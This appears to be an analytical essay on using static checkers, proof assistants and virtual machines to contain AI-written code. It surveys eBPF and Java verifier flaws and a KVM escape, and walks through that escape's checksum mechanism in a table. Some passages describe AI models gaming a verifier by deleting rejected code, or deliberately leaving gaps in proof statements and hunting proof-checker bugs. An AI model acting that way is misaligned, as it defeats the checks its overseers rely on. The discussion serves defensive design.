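Two of BMC's programs run in traffic control but on some paths return `XDP_PASS`, the "pass" constant for programs at the network card. The verifier misses the error because the bytecode contains only the constant's value, 2, which is also a legal return value in traffic control. Dasu and colleagues' Rust translation catches it because the two sets of return codes have different types.

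The leak in bashreadline has another cause. The verifier can require a program to write to a stack slot before reading it, but it waives this rule for users with the right to run tracing programs. This makes sense if such users write careful programs. However, the waiver depends on who loads the program, not on who wrote it. If an administrator loads an AI-written tracing program, the looser rules apply to it.

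However, a gate can enforce more rules without knowing what a program is for. Dasu and colleagues list obligations that hold for any correct program, such as initialising every byte it publishes, giving the true size of each buffer and checking for errors before using a result. They found 137 places in the 115 programs where the code ignored the result of a kernel function. Checks for these obligations can run on the source code, where the names and types still exist.

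The system cannot check correctness beyond these obligations, because it has no description of what each program should do. It uses the old program as the standard instead. That works for translation, but an AI that writes a new program has no old one to match. The researchers also exclude programs written to deceive their tools, for example with instructions to the model hidden in source-code comments. Their gate is meant to catch a model's mistakes and shortcuts, not attacks by a hostile author.

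### Proofs written by AI

The most direct support for the proposal comes from the gates themselves. Cai and colleagues and Vishwanathan and colleagues both used AI tools to write their Lean proofs. They could accept help from a system that makes mistakes because an AI error wastes time but does not weaken the result.

The usual objection to proofs has been the work they take. Cranelift's proofs, for example, had fallen behind the code when the faulty 2026 rule was added. If AI makes proofs easy to write and update, developers have less reason to leave them out.

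People must still get the statement to be proved right, as the gap in Agni's condition for dead branches showed. An AI allowed to write both the statement and the proof could leave a similar gap, by accident or on purpose. Cai and colleagues keep the statement short, but readers must also trust the definitions it depends on.

Proof assistants are static checks too. Lean and Rocq each have a kernel, a small core program that checks every proof, and a bug in it could let a false statement pass as proved. This has happened, and Rocq's developers keep a public list of such critical bugs. The risk is small for a research team whose AI assistant makes honest mistakes, because a random error in a proof is very unlikely to hit a kernel bug and also yield the theorem the team wants. An AI that searches for kernel bugs is more dangerous, since one could be enough to prove anything.

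Lean's defence is that other checkers can also check its proofs. A proof that two independently written checkers accept is much safer, because an attacker needs a step that both wrongly accept. The Kimera group's comparison of two Java verifiers used the same principle.

### New code and neglected code

Many verifier flaws arrived with new features or more precise analysis, as CVE-2022-23222 did with new pointer types. A gate for AI-written code would also be under pressure to expand, because users will want the AI to use new languages, libraries and devices, and each addition would need new rules.

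An operator could instead freeze the language. WebAssembly's first version could express any computation with four types and one page of rules, and AI systems can compile almost anything into a language that small. If the checker needs new rules, its developers can require a proof of each one, as Keel's do. Both approaches address flaws in the rules well, but not flaws in the engine or kernel around them.

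Flaws also survive in old code that few people examine. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes a flaw in the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. From 2010 until 2026, it remained in an optional path that most installations never use. AI agents from the security company XBOW found another flaw in networking code meant for IBM mainframes. Recent kernels had made that code reachable on ordinary computers, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. Human reviewers had thought the flaw too weak to matter.

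A checker whose code no longer changes is therefore safer only if people keep examining it. AI makes that easier for defenders, who can search the same old code as the attackers.

### Pressure to admit more

Developers extend a check to accept more programs when it rejects ones they need. The eBPF verifier grew partly for this reason, and BCF exists to admit safe programs that the verifier rejects. About a fifth of the rejections that Zheng and colleagues reproduced were of programs whose source was correct. The error messages also make repair hard. In 47 per cent of the cases the kernel returned the same general error code, and one message could have nine different causes.

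An AI author could relieve the pressure to loosen the check, because it can rewrite a program many times and the operator could leave the extra work to it. This worked only moderately well in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark of 75 repair tasks. Each model received either the verifier's log or a clearer diagnosis showing where the program lost the fact needed to verify it.

| Model | Repaired at the first try, with the log | Repaired at the first try, with the diagnosis |
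|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 | 38 |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 8 |

None of these was among the strongest models of 2026, so the best systems would probably do better. Qwen3.6 reached 44 with the diagnosis and one retry. The diagnosis helped every model, which suggests that clearer rejection messages are a low-effort alternative to a more permissive verifier.

The same feedback also helps an AI learn what the gate will accept. Zheng and colleagues found programs that passed the verifier but failed tests of their behavior. A model can get a program past the verifier by deleting the rejected memory access, but this breaks the program. An operator who lets an AI retry until it passes therefore needs a separate check that the program does what it is meant to do.

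Certificates are the other way to let a static check accept more programs, but the 13 bugs in BCF's checker show that their safety depends on proving the checker correct too.

### Outside the gate

Two-thirds of the eBPF defects that Chen and colleagues collected were in the runtime, and most Java exploits misused the library. If AI-written code runs on a similar system, a perfect static check would block only a minority of the ways the code could do harm.

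Defenders of static gates can answer that the proportion depends on what the accepted code may call. An eBPF program can call many kernel functions and an applet could call a large library, but a WebAssembly module can call only the functions its host supplies. An operator who gives AI-written code ten well-tested functions has far less surrounding code to worry about than one who gives it access to an operating system.

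But useful programs need access to functions outside their own code. A program that manages a company's mail has to be able to send mail, and no check of its memory accesses will show whether a given message is harmless. The specification therefore has to cover those functions as well as the code, and WebAssembly's draft rules got that part wrong.

### Virtual machines as the second barrier

The operators of all three systems eventually stopped relying on the verifier alone to contain untrusted code. Java gave up applets, Linux stopped ordinary users from loading eBPF programs, and Chrome confines WebAssembly in a restricted process. This suggests that anyone who runs AI-written code will want another safeguard in addition to static checks.

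The history supports this less clearly than it seems to, because the operators had other reasons. For example, Java's security manager had few users, and speculative execution posed risks in Linux. The cases do show that adding a second barrier took less effort than perfecting the first.

In 2026 many security companies recommended virtual machines as that barrier. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and the processor keeps its memory separate from everything else. Containers instead share one kernel, so a single kernel flaw can let a program out. Linux can run virtual machines through its KVM component, which Amazon's Firecracker uses to run small ones for untrusted code. A virtual machine needs no proof about the code inside and rejects no safe programs.

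Virtual machine isolation failed as well. In 2026 Vercel, which runs customers' code in small virtual machines, offered rewards to anyone who could break out of them. Paulos Yibelo, a security researcher, found a flaw in Linux that he named PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999). Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains the cause. When a virtual machine sends a network packet, it can leave the host's kernel to compute the checksum, a number used to detect damage in transit. The virtual machine tells the kernel where in the packet to write the result.

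| Step | What the host's kernel does | Header length in the packet | Size of the packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the packet's header | 20 bytes | 28 bytes |
| 2 | Writes the checksum where the virtual machine asked, on top of the header length | 60 bytes | 28 bytes |
| 3 | Copies the header into an outgoing packet | 60 bytes | 28 bytes |

At step 3 the kernel copies 60 bytes from a 28-byte packet, so the other 32 come from the host's own memory. The kernel had checked the header correctly, but then changed it and kept relying on the old check. Java's CVE-2012-1723 had a similar cause, because HotSpot also reused old checks.

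Yibelo then ran code as root on the host. According to iTnews, Firecracker was running as root without the jailer, the companion program that normally restricts it. Amazon said its own services were unaffected. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the researchers showed only the memory leak on Vercel's production machines and took full control only of machines in their own laboratory. According to Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, the flaw goes back to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008. Yibelo's team found it in three days with GPT-5.6 Sol as its main tool and spent less than $700 on the model.

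PwnEscape was in the networking code that serves KVM and Firecracker, not in either of them, much as most eBPF defects are outside the verifier. The barrier itself has had flaws too. The dormant flaw from 2010 was in KVM, and AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes one in Firecracker that might let an administrator inside the virtual machine run code on the host.

Even so, a virtual machine gives an attacker much less code to work on than a whole kernel does, and a second barrier makes the attacker find a second flaw. How much the second barrier adds depends on whether the two fail separately. OpenAI also ran its agents against an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF, a hardened kernel that exposes less code. They produced 21 root exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, which is only about a quarter more per exploit than in the main run. The two runs may have differed in other ways, but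 on these figures hardening reduced what there was to find by more than it raised the cost of each exploit.

AI can also write chained attacks. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. A browser relies on these two sandboxes when its WebAssembly validator fails.

Barriers built on the same software can fail together. An eBPF program that gets past the verifier runs in the host's kernel, and PwnEscape was in that kernel too, so the kernel is a single point of failure for a verifier and a virtual machine that share it. A virtual machine limits what a program can reach, while a gate can reject a faulty program before anyone gives it real data. A virtual machine would not have helped with bashreadline and filetop, because the data that leaked was in the kernel the programs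 were meant to observe.

Some operators used the two together against PwnEscape. Installing the patched kernel meant restarting the host and every virtual machine on it, so the hosting company Hetzner first put a temporary eBPF filter in front of the flaw. The filter could protect the virtual machines only after the kernel's verifier accepted it.
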